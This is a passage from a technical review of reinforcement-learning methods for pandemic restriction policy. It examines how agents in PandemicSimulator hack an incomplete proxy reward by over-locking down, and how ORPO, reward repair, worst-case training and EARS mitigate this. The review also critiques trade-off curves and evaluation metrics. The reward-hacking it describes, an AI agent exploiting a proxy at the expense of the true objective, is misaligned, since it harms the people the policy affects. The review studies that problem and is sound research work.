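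The guarantee is useful only if the agent never enters a situation that the reference policy never enters, because $\chi^2$ is otherwise infinite. The designer also needs to know $r$, which nobody can calculate without the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation between 0 and 1, there are problems in which a better policy exists but the right-hand side never rises above zero, so the bound can't certify any improvement. The right-hand side is exactly zero for the reference policy, so an agent that maximised the right-hand side perfectly would still do at least as well as that policy.

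In training, the agent maximises its total proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. No formula gives the shares $\mu_\pi$ for a simulated town, so the program estimates them. In each round, it runs the current and reference policies in the simulator and trains a second network to classify which of the two produced each situation. If the network assigns a probability near 1 that a situation came from the agent, the agent visits that situation far more often than the reference policy does, so the program subtracts a large penalty from its proxy reward. The program then updates the policy on the adjusted reward. Laidlaw and colleagues call this algorithm Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO).

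### Why similar daily choices can lead to different epidemics

A simpler penalty compares what the two policies would do in each state and ignores how often each policy reaches that state. It is easy to compute, and developers of language models commonly use it. The penalty can fail when small differences in behaviour add up over time.

Suppose the reference policy in PandemicSimulator raises the restriction stage by one on 10% of days and lowers it by one on 10%, whatever the state of the epidemic. In the long run, it spends a fifth of its time at each of the five stages. An agent that raises the stage on 12% of days and lowers it on 8% makes almost the same daily choices, but spends 38% of its time at the strictest stage and only 8% with no restrictions. The chi-squared divergence between the two policies is 0.008 for the daily action probabilities and 0.30, almost 40 times as large, for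 the shares of time at each stage.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on action probabilities can offer the guarantee above. For almost every common way of measuring the difference between two sets of probabilities, and any scaling of the penalty, there is a problem in which some policy improves the penalised objective but earns less true reward than the reference policy. Their proof uses a small artificial problem, so it doesn't establish that such a penalty will fail in an epidemic.

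The experiment is more direct evidence. The team trained agents on the incomplete pandemic reward with six penalties, which differ in what they compare and in how they measure the difference. Three use chi-squared divergence. The other three use Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities and so rises much more slowly. If the agent visits a situation 200 times as often as the reference policy does, chi-squared divergence works with the ratio of 200, and Kullback–Leibler divergence with its logarithm, 5.3. The table gives the median true reward of five training runs and their standard deviation:

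| What the penalty compares | Kullback–Leibler | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −12.29 ± 0.05 |
| States and actions visited | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −11.17 ± 0.17 |
| States visited | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −10.68 ± 0.15 |

The baselines are again −12.26 for the reference policy, −29.57 ± 6.86 for agents with no penalty, and −2.65 ± 0.83 for agents trained on the true reward.

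All six penalties prevented the collapse. Agents penalized on action probabilities performed about as well as the reference policy, while those penalized on visited states showed a real improvement. Penalties strong enough to prevent hacking also kept the agents close to the mediocre reference policy, and even the best result, −10.24, closed only about a fifth of the gap between that policy and an agent trained on the true reward.

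The theory favours chi-squared divergence, but on this task Kullback–Leibler divergence over visited states had the highest median, at −10.24 compared with −10.68 for chi-squared. The Kullback–Leibler runs also varied more, so the difference isn't convincing evidence for either divergence.

The team tried several strengths for each penalty and reported the one with the best true reward. A health ministry couldn't choose the strength this way, because it wouldn't have the true reward. But penalties on visited situations tended to work over a wider range of strengths than penalties on action probabilities, so a rough guess may be good enough for them.

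The reference policy may also make up for some of what the proxy reward omits. It imitates real governments, among other strategies, and governments rarely imposed strict lockdowns before the public could see an outbreak. An agent that stays close to this policy will tend to avoid the political damage of locking down early, even though its reward doesn't include that damage. But the penalty for departing from the policy would also discourage an early lockdown in an epidemic where one was the right decision.

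### Repairing the reward with comparisons

What if the only available reference policy is poor? Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, argue that a strong penalty then ties the agent to bad decisions, and a weak one lets it hack the proxy again. They change the reward instead. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, adds a learned correction $g$ to the proxy:

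$$r^{\text{repaired}}=r^{\text{proxy}}+g$$

The correction is a neural network that can give a different value to each step of the epidemic. It starts at zero.

Each round, the program trains an agent on the current reward, then simulates one set of epidemics under this agent and another under the reference policy. A judge compares pairs of epidemics, one from each set, and picks the better one. The program uses all the judgments collected so far to fit a new correction to the reward, and the next round trains a new agent on the corrected reward.

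To fit the correction, the program assumes that a judge is more likely to prefer epidemic $A$ to epidemic $B$ the larger the difference in their total rewards, $R_A$ and $R_B$:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge is equally likely to choose either epidemic when their totals are equal, and chooses the one with the better total 88% of the time when the totals differ by 2.

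Suppose the proxy gives −10 to an epidemic with a harsh early lockdown and −60 to one under the reference policy, but the judge prefers the second. The program could correct the proxy by lowering the first score or raising the second. Raising the second would teach the next agent to copy the reference policy, including its mistakes, so the method adds two terms to the fitting formula to favor lowering the first. One term discourages any correction to a pair that the proxy already ranks correctly. The other discourages corrections to the preferred epidemic in a pair that the proxy ranks wrongly. Both terms lose weight as the proxy's correct rankings accumulate.

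The method assumes that a hacked reward usually overrates some kind of behaviour rather than underrating it. A proxy that omits a cost, for example, overrates the behaviour that incurs it. Removing the two terms lowered the trained agents' scores and made their results much less stable. The method also did well on proxies that did not overrate behaviour.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once a round leaves the trained policy unchanged, that policy earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. The theorem requires noise-free answers covering every epidemic the two policies could produce. The answers must depend on how far each epidemic's decisions fell short of the best possible ones, and the repaired reward must agree with every answer. Training must also find the best policy for the repaired reward. The experiments don't meet these conditions, since the simulated judge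 makes random errors and compares total rewards. The theorem also doesn't guarantee the best policy. Once the agent beats the reference policy and the reward ranks the two correctly, further comparisons provide little basis for correcting the reward, even if a third policy would be better.

The pandemic experiment used the same reference policy as Laidlaw and colleagues and simulated epidemics of 192 steps. In each round, the team simulated 79 epidemics under each policy and compared every pair, which makes 6,241 comparisons. The baselines included:

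- an agent trained on the uncorrected proxy with the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties for this task
- agents whose reward came entirely from comparisons, with no proxy to start from
- agents trained on a proxy that the program corrected without the two extra terms, using comparisons selected by other rules

After two rounds, agents trained on the repaired reward scored substantially higher than all of the baselines on the pandemic task and also beat the reference policy. Some baselines could catch up with enough comparisons, but their scores fluctuated between rounds, so a user who couldn't see the true reward wouldn't know when to stop. The scores are averages of three training runs. The advantage over each baseline was statistically significant in at least one round, which is a modest claim because several rounds were tested.

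A further test trained agents for longer on the repaired rewards. With the pandemic reward, longer training gave the same or better true reward. In the insulin simulator, it eventually made the results worse, which suggests that the repaired reward could still be exploited.

The team tuned its networks on comparisons that included epidemics managed by an agent trained on the true reward. It tuned the reward-learning baselines the same way, so the ranking of the methods is probably fair, but a real user would have to tune without such an agent.

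The number of comparisons is the main practical obstacle. At one minute per pair, a single round would take a person 104 hours. An expert whose judgements were consistent could avoid most of that work by sorting the 158 epidemics from best to worst, which takes roughly 1,000 comparisons. In the experiment, a program made all the comparisons using the true reward, including political cost. The method also matched or beat the baselines when the reference policy was randomly initialised, so the comparisons can make up for a poor starting point.

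### Two descriptions of the hacked policy

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the hacked pandemic policy as keeping restrictions high even when infection rates are low. The policy Pan and colleagues reported in 2022 was milder. It imposed restrictions early, but its average restriction stage was low. Both policies incur the political cost that the reward omits, but living under a short early lockdown would be very different from living under a long one.

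The simulator probably doesn't explain the difference, because the later team says it used the same environment and configuration as the earlier teams, but the training did differ. Pan and colleagues compared networks of different sizes, while the later team started each agent as a copy of the reference policy and trained it for fewer steps than Laidlaw and colleagues did. An agent could learn to tighten restrictions before it learns that reopening is safe.

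The reward weights could also produce a long lockdown. If infections count heavily enough compared with restrictions, the agent gains from staying locked down in case the virus returns. Alternatively, the two descriptions may be of similar policies at different moments, since a successful lockdown brings infections down while it is still in force. Comparing the average restriction stage of both policies over the same period would settle the question.

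### Training against the worst plausible reward

ORPO trains the agent on one proxy and penalises departures from the reference policy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider every reward that has a chosen correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible on the worst of them.

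Let $P$ be the proxy after rescaling, so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1 under the reference policy. Any other reward on the same scale that has correlation $r$ with it can be written as

$$R=rP+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;U$$

where $U$ is also on that scale and is uncorrelated with $P$. The first part is fixed, so the worst reward comes from the worst choice of $U$. That choice gives low values to situations the agent visits more often than the reference policy does, and high values to those it visits less often. If $\bar P$ is the agent's average of $P$, its average reward in the worst case is

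$$r\bar P-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\bar P^2}$$

Subtracting $\bar P^2$ makes this penalty more selective than ORPO's. Part of the agent's departure from the reference policy raises the proxy, and no choice of $U$ can make that part count against the agent, because $U$ is uncorrelated with $P$. The penalty applies only to the rest of the departure.

In the same units, ORPO maximises $\bar P-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Both expressions equal zero when $\bar P=\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, so the two methods agree about which policies are certain to beat the reference policy. They can disagree about which of those policies is best. Here are two invented ones, with $r=0.9$:

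| Policy | Proxy gain $\bar P$ | $\chi^2$ | ORPO's objective | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| B | 1.0 | 2.8 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

ORPO slightly favors policy B, which has the higher proxy reward. Worst-case training favors policy A, because almost all of A's differences from the reference policy contribute to its proxy gain, while most of B's don't.

The agent's gain in true reward over the reference policy is guaranteed to be at least the worst-case figure only if the true reward belongs to the set considered and the agent avoids situations that the reference policy never visits. In those situations the correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward could be. The designer has to choose $r$ without knowing the real correlation, and it is safer to guess too low than too high. If the guess is too low, the guarantee still holds when the agent raises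 the proxy, but it may fail if the guess is too high.

Unrestricted worst-case rewards can be hard to interpret because they may assign a different value to every situation. A second version of the method therefore assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The worst-case reward is then a short list of weights, which officials can read to see what kind of harm would count most against the recommended policy.

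If the list of features includes the missing political cost, the worst-case reward can give it weight even though the proxy gives it none, so the agent has to prepare for that possibility. If the list omits it, this version can account for it only through listed features that rise and fall with it. The unrestricted version doesn't need a list, but it has to guard against every harm that fits the correlation, including some that no one would care about, so it may be overcautious.

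Liu, Sun and Zheng tested both versions in five environments and report a better worst-case reward than ORPO's in all of them. They trained their agents on that same reward, so their second comparison, across a wide range of correlations between the proxy and the true reward, is more useful. In it, both versions had a higher average reward than ORPO, and their rewards varied less. They also show that robustness depends heavily on accurate estimates of how often each policy visits each situation. In a large simulator, these estimates are least reliable for rare situations, where the danger of hacking is greatest.

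### Starting from a written description

The methods described so far need a proxy and, in the published experiments, many simulated epidemics. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) build a reward before simulating any epidemics. Their method, Experience-free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), starts from a short task description and code that describes what the agent can observe. People can add a written statement of their objectives.

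Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, then hold a structured conversation about what people might care about. They work out which concerns the simulator's data can measure and write each of these as a feature, in the form of a small program. In the pandemic task, the features might include the share of people in critical condition and the severity of the current restriction stage. The models also guess the lowest and highest total that each feature could reach over a whole epidemic.

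To find the weights, the program next invents epidemics by drawing each feature's total at random from the range guessed for it. A judge, either a person or a language model that has read the statement of objectives, then compares the epidemics in pairs. The epidemics in each pair differ in at most two features so that the judge can see the trade-off. Many of these epidemics could never happen, but comparing them can still reveal someone's priorities.

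Say that epidemic A has 300 patient-days in critical care and 100 stage-days of restriction, where a day at stage 3 counts as three stage-days. Epidemic B has 100 patient-days and 300 stage-days. With weights $w_h$ and $w_g$ on the two harms, a judge who prefers A is saying that

$$300\,w_h+100\,w_g<100\,w_h+300\,w_g$$

which means that a stage-day is worse than a patient-day. Each answer rules out some weights. The program chooses the next pair by looking for one on which the remaining weights disagree most, so that a small number of questions goes a long way.

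The weighted sum cannot fully capture political cost if its only features are strictness and infections, because political cost also depends on when restrictions apply. Suppose two epidemics have the same total strictness and the same total infections, and each has 50 strict days and 50 days with few infections, but these days coincide in only one of them. Any set of weights gives both epidemics the same total reward. To distinguish them, the models would have to write a separate feature for strict restrictions on days with few infections.

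If officials write that they object to tightening restrictions without visible need, or to rules that repeatedly change back and forth, the models can turn each objection into a feature, such as a count of stage changes. The comparisons shown to the judge will not include a harm that neither the officials nor the models identified.

The team scored each learned reward by how closely its ranking of simulated runs matched the true reward's ranking. They used 500 runs each for pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and highway driving. A score of 1 means that the two rewards order every pair of runs the same way, 0 means that they agree on half the pairs, and −1 means that they agree on none. A score of 0.8 therefore means that they agree on 90% of pairs, ignoring ties.

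An alternative to EARS is to ask a language model to write the reward function directly. Even when the model was given an extremely detailed description of the true reward, the function it wrote was often no closer to the true reward than one written without any description. EARS recovered much closer rewards, whether the answers to its comparisons came from the true reward or from a language model that had read a statement of objectives. With answers from the true reward, EARS needed no more comparisons than a method that used real runs from the simulator.

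These results suggest that EARS captures stated priorities better than direct prompting does, but they are weaker evidence that the learned reward is safe to optimise. The 500 test runs came from agents at various points in their training on the true reward. An agent trained on the learned reward could produce epidemics unlike any in those runs, which is how correlation failed in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments. The support for EARS is also only experimental, and EARS has no bound like ORPO's on how badly a trained agent can do.

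### What the methods ask of people

The four methods make different demands on a health ministry:

| Method | Proxy reward | Reference policy | Comparisons | Other choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Required | Required, preferably good | None | Strength of the penalty |
| Reward repair | Required | Required, can be poor | Thousands per round in the pandemic test | When to stop |
| Worst-case training | Required | Required | None | Assumed correlation, and features in the second version |
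| EARS | Not required | Not required | Between invented epidemics | What to put in the written description |

ORPO and worst-case training require the least effort, but someone has to supply a number that depends on the unknown true reward. For a disease like COVID-19, a reference policy is easy to find because governments' decisions are on record. For a new disease that spreads differently, copying those decisions could produce a reference policy that leads to the wrong situations, and both guarantees would then require the agent to stay close to that policy.

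Comparing outcomes may suit officials better than stating weights, which the Greek officials were reluctant to do. But choosing between two concrete outcomes still commits them to a trade-off, which the program can infer from their answers. Officials who wanted to keep their priorities flexible might object to that as well.

A language model can make thousands of comparisons cheaply, but it has to interpret the officials' written statement in cases they never considered. Checking a sample of its answers with the officials would show how often they disagree with the model.

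The pandemic results for all four methods come from PandemicSimulator and its variants, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built largely on Laidlaw and colleagues' code, so the experiments are not independent replications. Researchers also wrote the true reward, so a method that recovers the political cost has only matched their formula. No health official or member of the public judged an epidemic in the reward-repair or EARS experiments. To test the methods against a standard that researchers hadn't written, a study could ask a group of these people to compare simulated epidemics, train an agent on their answers, and have a second group judge the resulting policy.

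## Constraints, trade-off curves and measures outside the reward

ORPO, reward repair, worst-case training and EARS all give the agent a single score to maximise. Designers can instead treat each harm separately, either by setting limits on them or by computing many policies and letting officials choose among the trade-offs. They can also judge a trained agent by measures not used in its training. These designs make some bad policies easier to spot, but none of them reveals a harm that nobody measures.

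### Limits on deaths and economic losses

The EpidemiOptim toolbox treats deaths and lost economic output as separate costs. In their test on the Paris region, Colas and colleagues trained one network to estimate future deaths and another to estimate future economic losses. The program combines the two estimates only when the agent chooses an action. The agent picks the action with the lowest value of

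$$(1-w)\,\frac{D}{650}+w\,E$$

where $D$ is the expected number of future deaths, $E$ is the expected future loss in billions of euros, and $w$ is the weight on the economy, from 0 to 1. With $w=0.5$, preventing a death is worth about 1.5 million euros. (The totals printed in the paper's figures imply the 650. Its text gives 65,000, which would make a death a hundred times cheaper.)

Because the weight enters so late, officials can change it with a slider and get a new policy without retraining the agent. But only part of the slider is useful. With weights below 0.2 the agent always locked down, and with weights above 0.8 it never did.

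Users can also cap the year's total deaths or total losses. Designers usually enforce a limit by adding a large penalty to the reward, but Colas and colleagues expected a network to have trouble learning the sudden jump this creates. They instead trained two more networks to estimate how many future weeks will be over each cap. The agent considers only actions for which this estimate is below 1. If there are none, it takes the action with the smallest expected violation.

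| Weight on the economy | Cap on losses | Cap on deaths | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | None | None | Locked down in repeated cycles |
| 0.3 | €55 billion | None | Stopped cycling and kept within the cap |
| 0.7 | None | None | Never locked down |
| 0.7 | None | 30,500 | Locked down enough to keep within the cap |
| 0.3 | €55 billion | 15,000 | Kept within the cap on deaths but exceeded the cap on losses |

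"None" means the cap was at its loosest setting, €160 billion or 62,000 deaths. Each row describes a single simulated epidemic, so the table can't show how reliably the agent respects its limits.

In the second row, the cap on losses ended the cycling without any switching penalty, because a year of repeated lockdowns would have exceeded the cap. In the last row, the agent couldn't meet both caps. It exceeded the economic cap because of the program's estimates of future violations, not because anyone had chosen to relax that cap. The agent had also trained with at most one tight cap at a time, so it had little preparation for this case.

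The rule allows a higher risk of a breach late in the year than early on, because once deaths pass their cap, every remaining week counts as a violation. With 20 weeks left, the agent rules out an action that carries a 5% risk of an immediate breach, but with two weeks left it accepts any risk below 50%. This follows from the formula if the count stops at the end of the year, though Colas and colleagues don't discuss it.

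### How a limit can act as a cut-off

Suppose a designer used the same method to keep the town from the earlier examples within its 100 hospital beds. Whenever the town could still avoid a breach without a lockdown, the agent could either lock down or open, and an agent with a high weight on the economy would open. The limit could therefore produce the same cycle of closing and reopening as a capacity term. Colas and colleagues didn't test a limit on beds, so this is an inference from their method.

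An agent can treat a cap on a yearly total as an allowance. With $w=1$, the main score counts deaths only through the lost output of workers who die, so the agent has little reason to prevent deaths below the cap. With a lower weight, the main score still counts every death. Under a cap on economic losses, an agent that has used up its 55 billion euros by autumn can't lock down against a winter wave without exceeding the limit.

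### Trade-off curves

Instead of choosing weights or limits in advance, designers can compute a range of policies and show officials what each would cost. The policies worth showing are the Pareto-optimal ones. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Plotted against each other, the costs of these policies form a trade-off curve, or Pareto front. Here are three invented policies:

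| Policy | Deaths | Economic loss (€ billion) | Weeks of closed schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 60 | 30 |
| B | 10,000 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 12,000 | 40 | 4 |

If the objectives are deaths and economic loss, A and B are Pareto-optimal. C isn't, because B has fewer deaths and a smaller loss. If weeks of school closure are added as an objective, C is also Pareto-optimal, because it closes schools for far fewer weeks than the others. A program that optimized only deaths and economic loss would have discarded C before officials saw it. **The curve leaves out any cost that isn't included in the objectives**, and officials can't correct for this by choosing a different point on it. They may even trust the curve more than a single recommendation, because it looks like a complete set of options.

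A trade-off curve can have gaps even when the objectives are right. Many programs build the curve by training agents on weighted sums of the objectives, using different weights. A fourth policy, D, might result in 7,000 deaths and a loss of 50 billion euros. None of A, B and C is better than D on both counts, so D belongs on the curve. But D scores better than A only if preventing a death is worth less than 2 million euros, and better than B only if it is worth more than 6.7 million. No weight satisfies both conditions, so this method always leaves D off the curve.

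Colas and colleagues avoided this problem with one of their algorithms, NSGA-II, an evolutionary method that compares policies on both costs directly. But it didn't produce the best curve everywhere. Below about 1,000 deaths, agents trained separately on weighted sums of the costs saved around 20 billion euros compared with NSGA-II. Above 25,000 deaths, NSGA-II saved 10 to 15 billion euros compared with those agents. A published curve therefore shows the best policies the search found, which may be much worse than the best policies available.

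Averages can also hide large differences between epidemics. One NSGA-II policy averages about 30,000 deaths and 40 billion euros on the trade-off curve, but individual epidemics under it ended with more than 50,000 deaths or fewer than 1,000. The simulator draws new disease parameters for each epidemic and delays the first decision by up to 21 days, and the policy behaved differently depending on these conditions. An official who chose this policy as a moderate compromise would be gambling between two extreme outcomes.

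### A curve with free vaccination

In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL*, Chen and Zilka (2025) used multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) to train one network to produce policies for many different priorities. The network receives the state of the epidemic and the outcomes the user wants, and chooses levels from 0 to 10 for closures, vaccination and quarantine. Its objectives are to minimise infections, deaths and economic cost over 50 days.

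The simulator is a compartmental model with random fluctuations. To calibrate it, Chen and Zilka tried 20 transmission rates and kept the one whose growth rates best matched those of real countries during periods without restrictions. They then compared simulated and recorded case totals in six countries. The average error ranged from 29% for the United Kingdom to 91% for the United States. This measure compares the area under the two curves, so a simulation could score well even if its peaks fell in the wrong weeks.

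An earlier study by Wan and colleagues, which also produced policies for a range of trade-offs, used a simpler simulator. As Chen and Zilka describe it, the numbers of people infected and removed in a region at each step are random draws:

$$\text{infected}\sim\text{Poisson}\!\left(\beta_j\,\frac{SI}{M}\right),\qquad \text{removed}\sim\text{Binomial}(I,\zeta)$$

Here $M$ is the region's population, $\beta_j$ is the transmission rate under restriction level $j$, and $\zeta$ is the chance that an infectious person recovers, dies or goes into isolation during that step. Wan and colleagues used data from China and, unlike most teams, checked their simulator against real outbreaks in the regions they studied. Chen and Zilka's version of that simulator overestimated British cases about 480-fold. Chen and Zilka blame the type of model, but they describe fitting only their own simulator to the new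 data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the original worked in China.

The main trade-offs came from simulated epidemics in which about 1.5% of the population was infected at the start:

- When the user asked for a balance, the agent applied moderate measures throughout, at levels below 3.
- When the user put infections first, it started with strict measures and eased them as cases fell.
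- When the user put the economy first, it did nothing, and infections and deaths were several times higher.

Chen and Zilka note that real governments' measures also tended to stay below level 3, and take this as a sign that the agent learned realistic policies. The simulated disease is also unusually easy to control. Its parameters imply a basic reproduction number of about 1.4, compared with 2.3 in Saeidpour and Rohani's model and 3.5 in Beregi and Parag's, so closures just above level 2 are enough to stop growth. When Chen and Zilka doubled the number of daily contacts to represent a dense city, controlling the epidemic cost nearly three times as much. With spending held at the original level, infections peaked almost 16 times higher.

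The economic cost at each step is

$$a^{c}_t+5\,a^{q}_t\,\frac{I_t}{S_t}$$

where $a^c_t$ is the level of closures and $a^q_t$ the level of quarantine. Chen and Zilka acknowledge that they didn't calibrate this formula against real costs. Vaccination doesn't appear in it, or in either of the other objectives, so vaccinating people is free at every point on the curve. Officials can't use the curve to decide how much to spend on vaccines.

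Free vaccination also provides a simple test of the curve, because a Pareto-optimal policy should use as much of it as helps. The policy that put the economy first used none. At the maximum level, it could have vaccinated about a fifth of susceptible people over the 50 days and prevented infections and deaths at no cost, so it isn't Pareto-optimal by Chen and Zilka's objectives. They built each curve from only 20 simulated runs of the trained agent. Those runs began with 1,000 infections, but they had trained the agent on epidemics that began with 1 to 20. Either the small number of runs or the difference in starting infections could explain the missed improvement.

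The third objective adds very little to the other two. About 1% of infected people die in this simulator, whatever the agent does, because the death rate doesn't rise when hospitals are full. Deaths therefore follow infections almost exactly, and the curve effectively shows the trade-off between infections and restrictions.

### Ranking algorithms by more than reward

A team can also choose among trained agents using measures other than the reward. Gaur, Deshkar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning*, compared eight versions of two learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3, in a simulated community of 1,000 people over 100 days. Some versions added uncertainty to the agent's actions, its observations or both. Each week the agent set the timing of a lockdown and of vaccination drives for three age groups.

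The team ranked the algorithms on five measures and combined the ranks. Two measures are average rewards, one from training and one from test runs. Two others record how many different situations and actions the algorithm explored in training. The fifth is the share of test sequences that end in the best state, with fewer than 5% of people mildly ill, fewer than 5% in hospital and fewer than 5% of households in severe financial trouble. These were the four algorithms with the highest training rewards when effective masks were plentiful:

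| Algorithm | Mean training reward | Sequences ending in the best state | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, uncertain actions and observations | 2.940 | 100% | 2 |
| DDPG | 2.938 | 100% | 3 |
| DDPG, uncertain observations | 2.871 | 79% | 3 |
| TD3 | 2.853 | 35% | 1 |

The combined ranking does differ from a ranking by reward. Plain TD3 came first overall even though it was fourth on reward and reached the best state in only about a third of its sequences. It won because it had explored more, which is a fact about its training and not about the policy it would recommend. (Its lead is also smaller than published. Its ranks on the five printed measures add up to 13 or 14, depending on how one treats ties, and not to the 9 that the paper reports.)

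The only outcome measure ranked these four algorithms in the same order as their training rewards, apart from the tie at the top, and the other four never reached the best state. When effective masks were scarce, the two rankings differed by one swapped pair. Gaur and colleagues are right that a gap of 0.002 in mean reward is too small to choose an algorithm by. But their results don't show a high reward alongside a bad outcome, and their outcome measure was unlikely to reveal such a case because it covers the same concerns they trained the agents on: infections, hospital patients and household finances.

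### One person, five rewards

Comparing agents trained on different rewards requires a measure that doesn't depend on any of those rewards. *Reward Engineering for Spatial Epidemic Simulations* (Rakhshandehroo and Coombs, 2025) compares agents in its simulator, ContagionRL, by the number of steps before the agent's first infection, up to 512. The agent is one person moving among 40 others on a square grid, ten of whom are infected at the start. At each step it chooses where to move and how closely to follow precautions such as wearing a mask. Full adherence cuts the rate at which it catches the virus by 80%.

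The team trained agents on five rewards:

- a constant reward for every step without infection
- a reward for keeping the probability of infection low
- a combination of those two
- a reward for distance from the nearest susceptible or infected person
- a "potential field" reward, in which other people push the agent away, infected people twice as strongly as susceptible ones

The last of these is

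$$r_t=0.1\,h_t+0.2\,\alpha_t+0.7\,m_t$$

where $h_t$ is 1 if the agent is uninfected and 0 otherwise, $\alpha_t$ is its adherence to precautions, and $m_t$ measures how well its movement follows the combined push from everyone else.

Rakhshandehroo and Coombs trained three agents on each reward and ran each agent through 100 episodes, for a total of 300 episodes per reward. Agents trained on the potential field stayed uninfected longest on average. The constant reward gave poor results, even though its undiscounted total equals the number of steps without infection, the measure used to compare all the agents. They attribute this to the constant reward giving the agent too little guidance about what to do next. A reward that states the goal accurately can therefore be a poor one to learn from, which is a good reason to train agents on one formula and evaluate them with another.

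The team also removed parts of the potential-field reward one at a time. Removing either the adherence term or the part that rewards moving in the right direction significantly reduced performance. Removing $h_t$, the only term that records whether the agent is healthy, made no significant difference.

A simple hand-written rule takes full precautions and always steps away from the nearest infected person. When the other people moved at random, the rule stayed uninfected significantly longer in pairwise tests than agents from all three learning algorithms the team tried, though the average times were similar. When the other people commuted between home and work, a trained agent clearly beat the rule.

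Even a common measure needs checking. With the potential-field agent present, the other 40 people had 21% fewer new infections per step than with an agent that moved at random. This may be because longer episodes include more of the period after the initial surge. Rakhshandehroo and Coombs instead suggest that an agent that avoids infection can't pass the virus on, but an episode ends as soon as the agent is infected, so even a careless agent can't infect anyone.

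These results may not carry over to a government. None of the five rewards penalizes precautions, and the agents learned to follow them very closely under every reward. A government has to weigh the harm restrictions cause against the infections they prevent. It also has to reduce infection in the whole population, whereas a person can avoid infection by moving away from it, without slowing the epidemic. Movement changes the agent's risk at the next step, but a government waits a week or more to see the effect of a lockdown. Nobody else in ContagionRL learns or changes their behaviour in response to the agent, as a population under restrictions would.

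### An evaluation in two stages

*A Two-Stage Simulation Framework for Evaluating AI Policy Recommendations* (Abdollahi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025 Winter Simulation Conference) first compares an agent with real governments, then uses a simulator. Each week, the agent chooses among three levels of lockdown and three levels of travel restriction. Its reward is the decrease in infections, plus half the decrease in deaths, plus half the increase in recoveries, with no penalty for restrictions.

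In the first stage, the team trained the agent on data from 186 countries and compared its choices with governments' decisions on data it hadn't seen. The agent chose moderate travel restrictions almost every time, with a moderate lockdown in 57% of cases and no lockdown in 41%, and it never chose a strict lockdown. Governments imposed neither a lockdown nor travel restrictions in 57% of cases. After 100 weeks, the agent's total reward was about 12.5% of the population, compared with 9.5% for governments.

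Abdollahi and colleagues describe the agent's approach as balanced, but its reward doesn't penalize restrictions. If strict lockdowns reduce infections most, the agent should use them freely. It may not have done so because governments tended to impose strict lockdowns when infections were surging, so an agent could learn from the data to associate them with rising cases. The authors don't test this explanation, though they do warn that the comparison leaves out the economic and political constraints governments faced.

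Historical data can't show what would have happened if a government had acted differently. The second stage addresses this with a compartmental simulator, in which each decision changes the epidemic that the agent faces next. The simulator can also generate outbreaks unlike any on record. This could be valuable, but the published test makes little use of it. The team trained an agent in the simulator for 1,000 episodes and compared the first fifth of training with the last. The three outcomes that the reward counts all improved, with fewer infections, fewer deaths and more recoveries. The results show that the agent learned, but the test didn't compare it with another strategy or measure the burden of the restrictions. A harder test would be to run the agent from the first stage in the simulator without further training.

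### Checks worth running

These studies, together with the reward-hacking experiments, suggest several checks that a team could run on a trained agent before anyone relies on its advice:

- Count how often restrictions change in each episode. Arango and Pelov partly did this by reporting average cycle lengths. Colas and colleagues describe cycles but don't count them.
- Plot how much time the epidemic spends just below and just above each cut-off. None of these teams has done so for a hospital limit.
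- Score the trained policy on costs that its reward omits. Pan and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues did this with a simulated political cost.
- Show individual epidemics as well as averages. Colas and colleagues did, which is how they found the policy with two opposite outcomes.
- Judge agents trained on different rewards by one common measure. Rakhshandehroo and Coombs did this for a single person.
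- Turn every action that has no cost up to its maximum and see whether the results improve. Chen and Zilka don't report trying this with vaccination.
- Run the trained agent, without further training, in a simulator built by someone else. None of the five studies in this section reports such a test.
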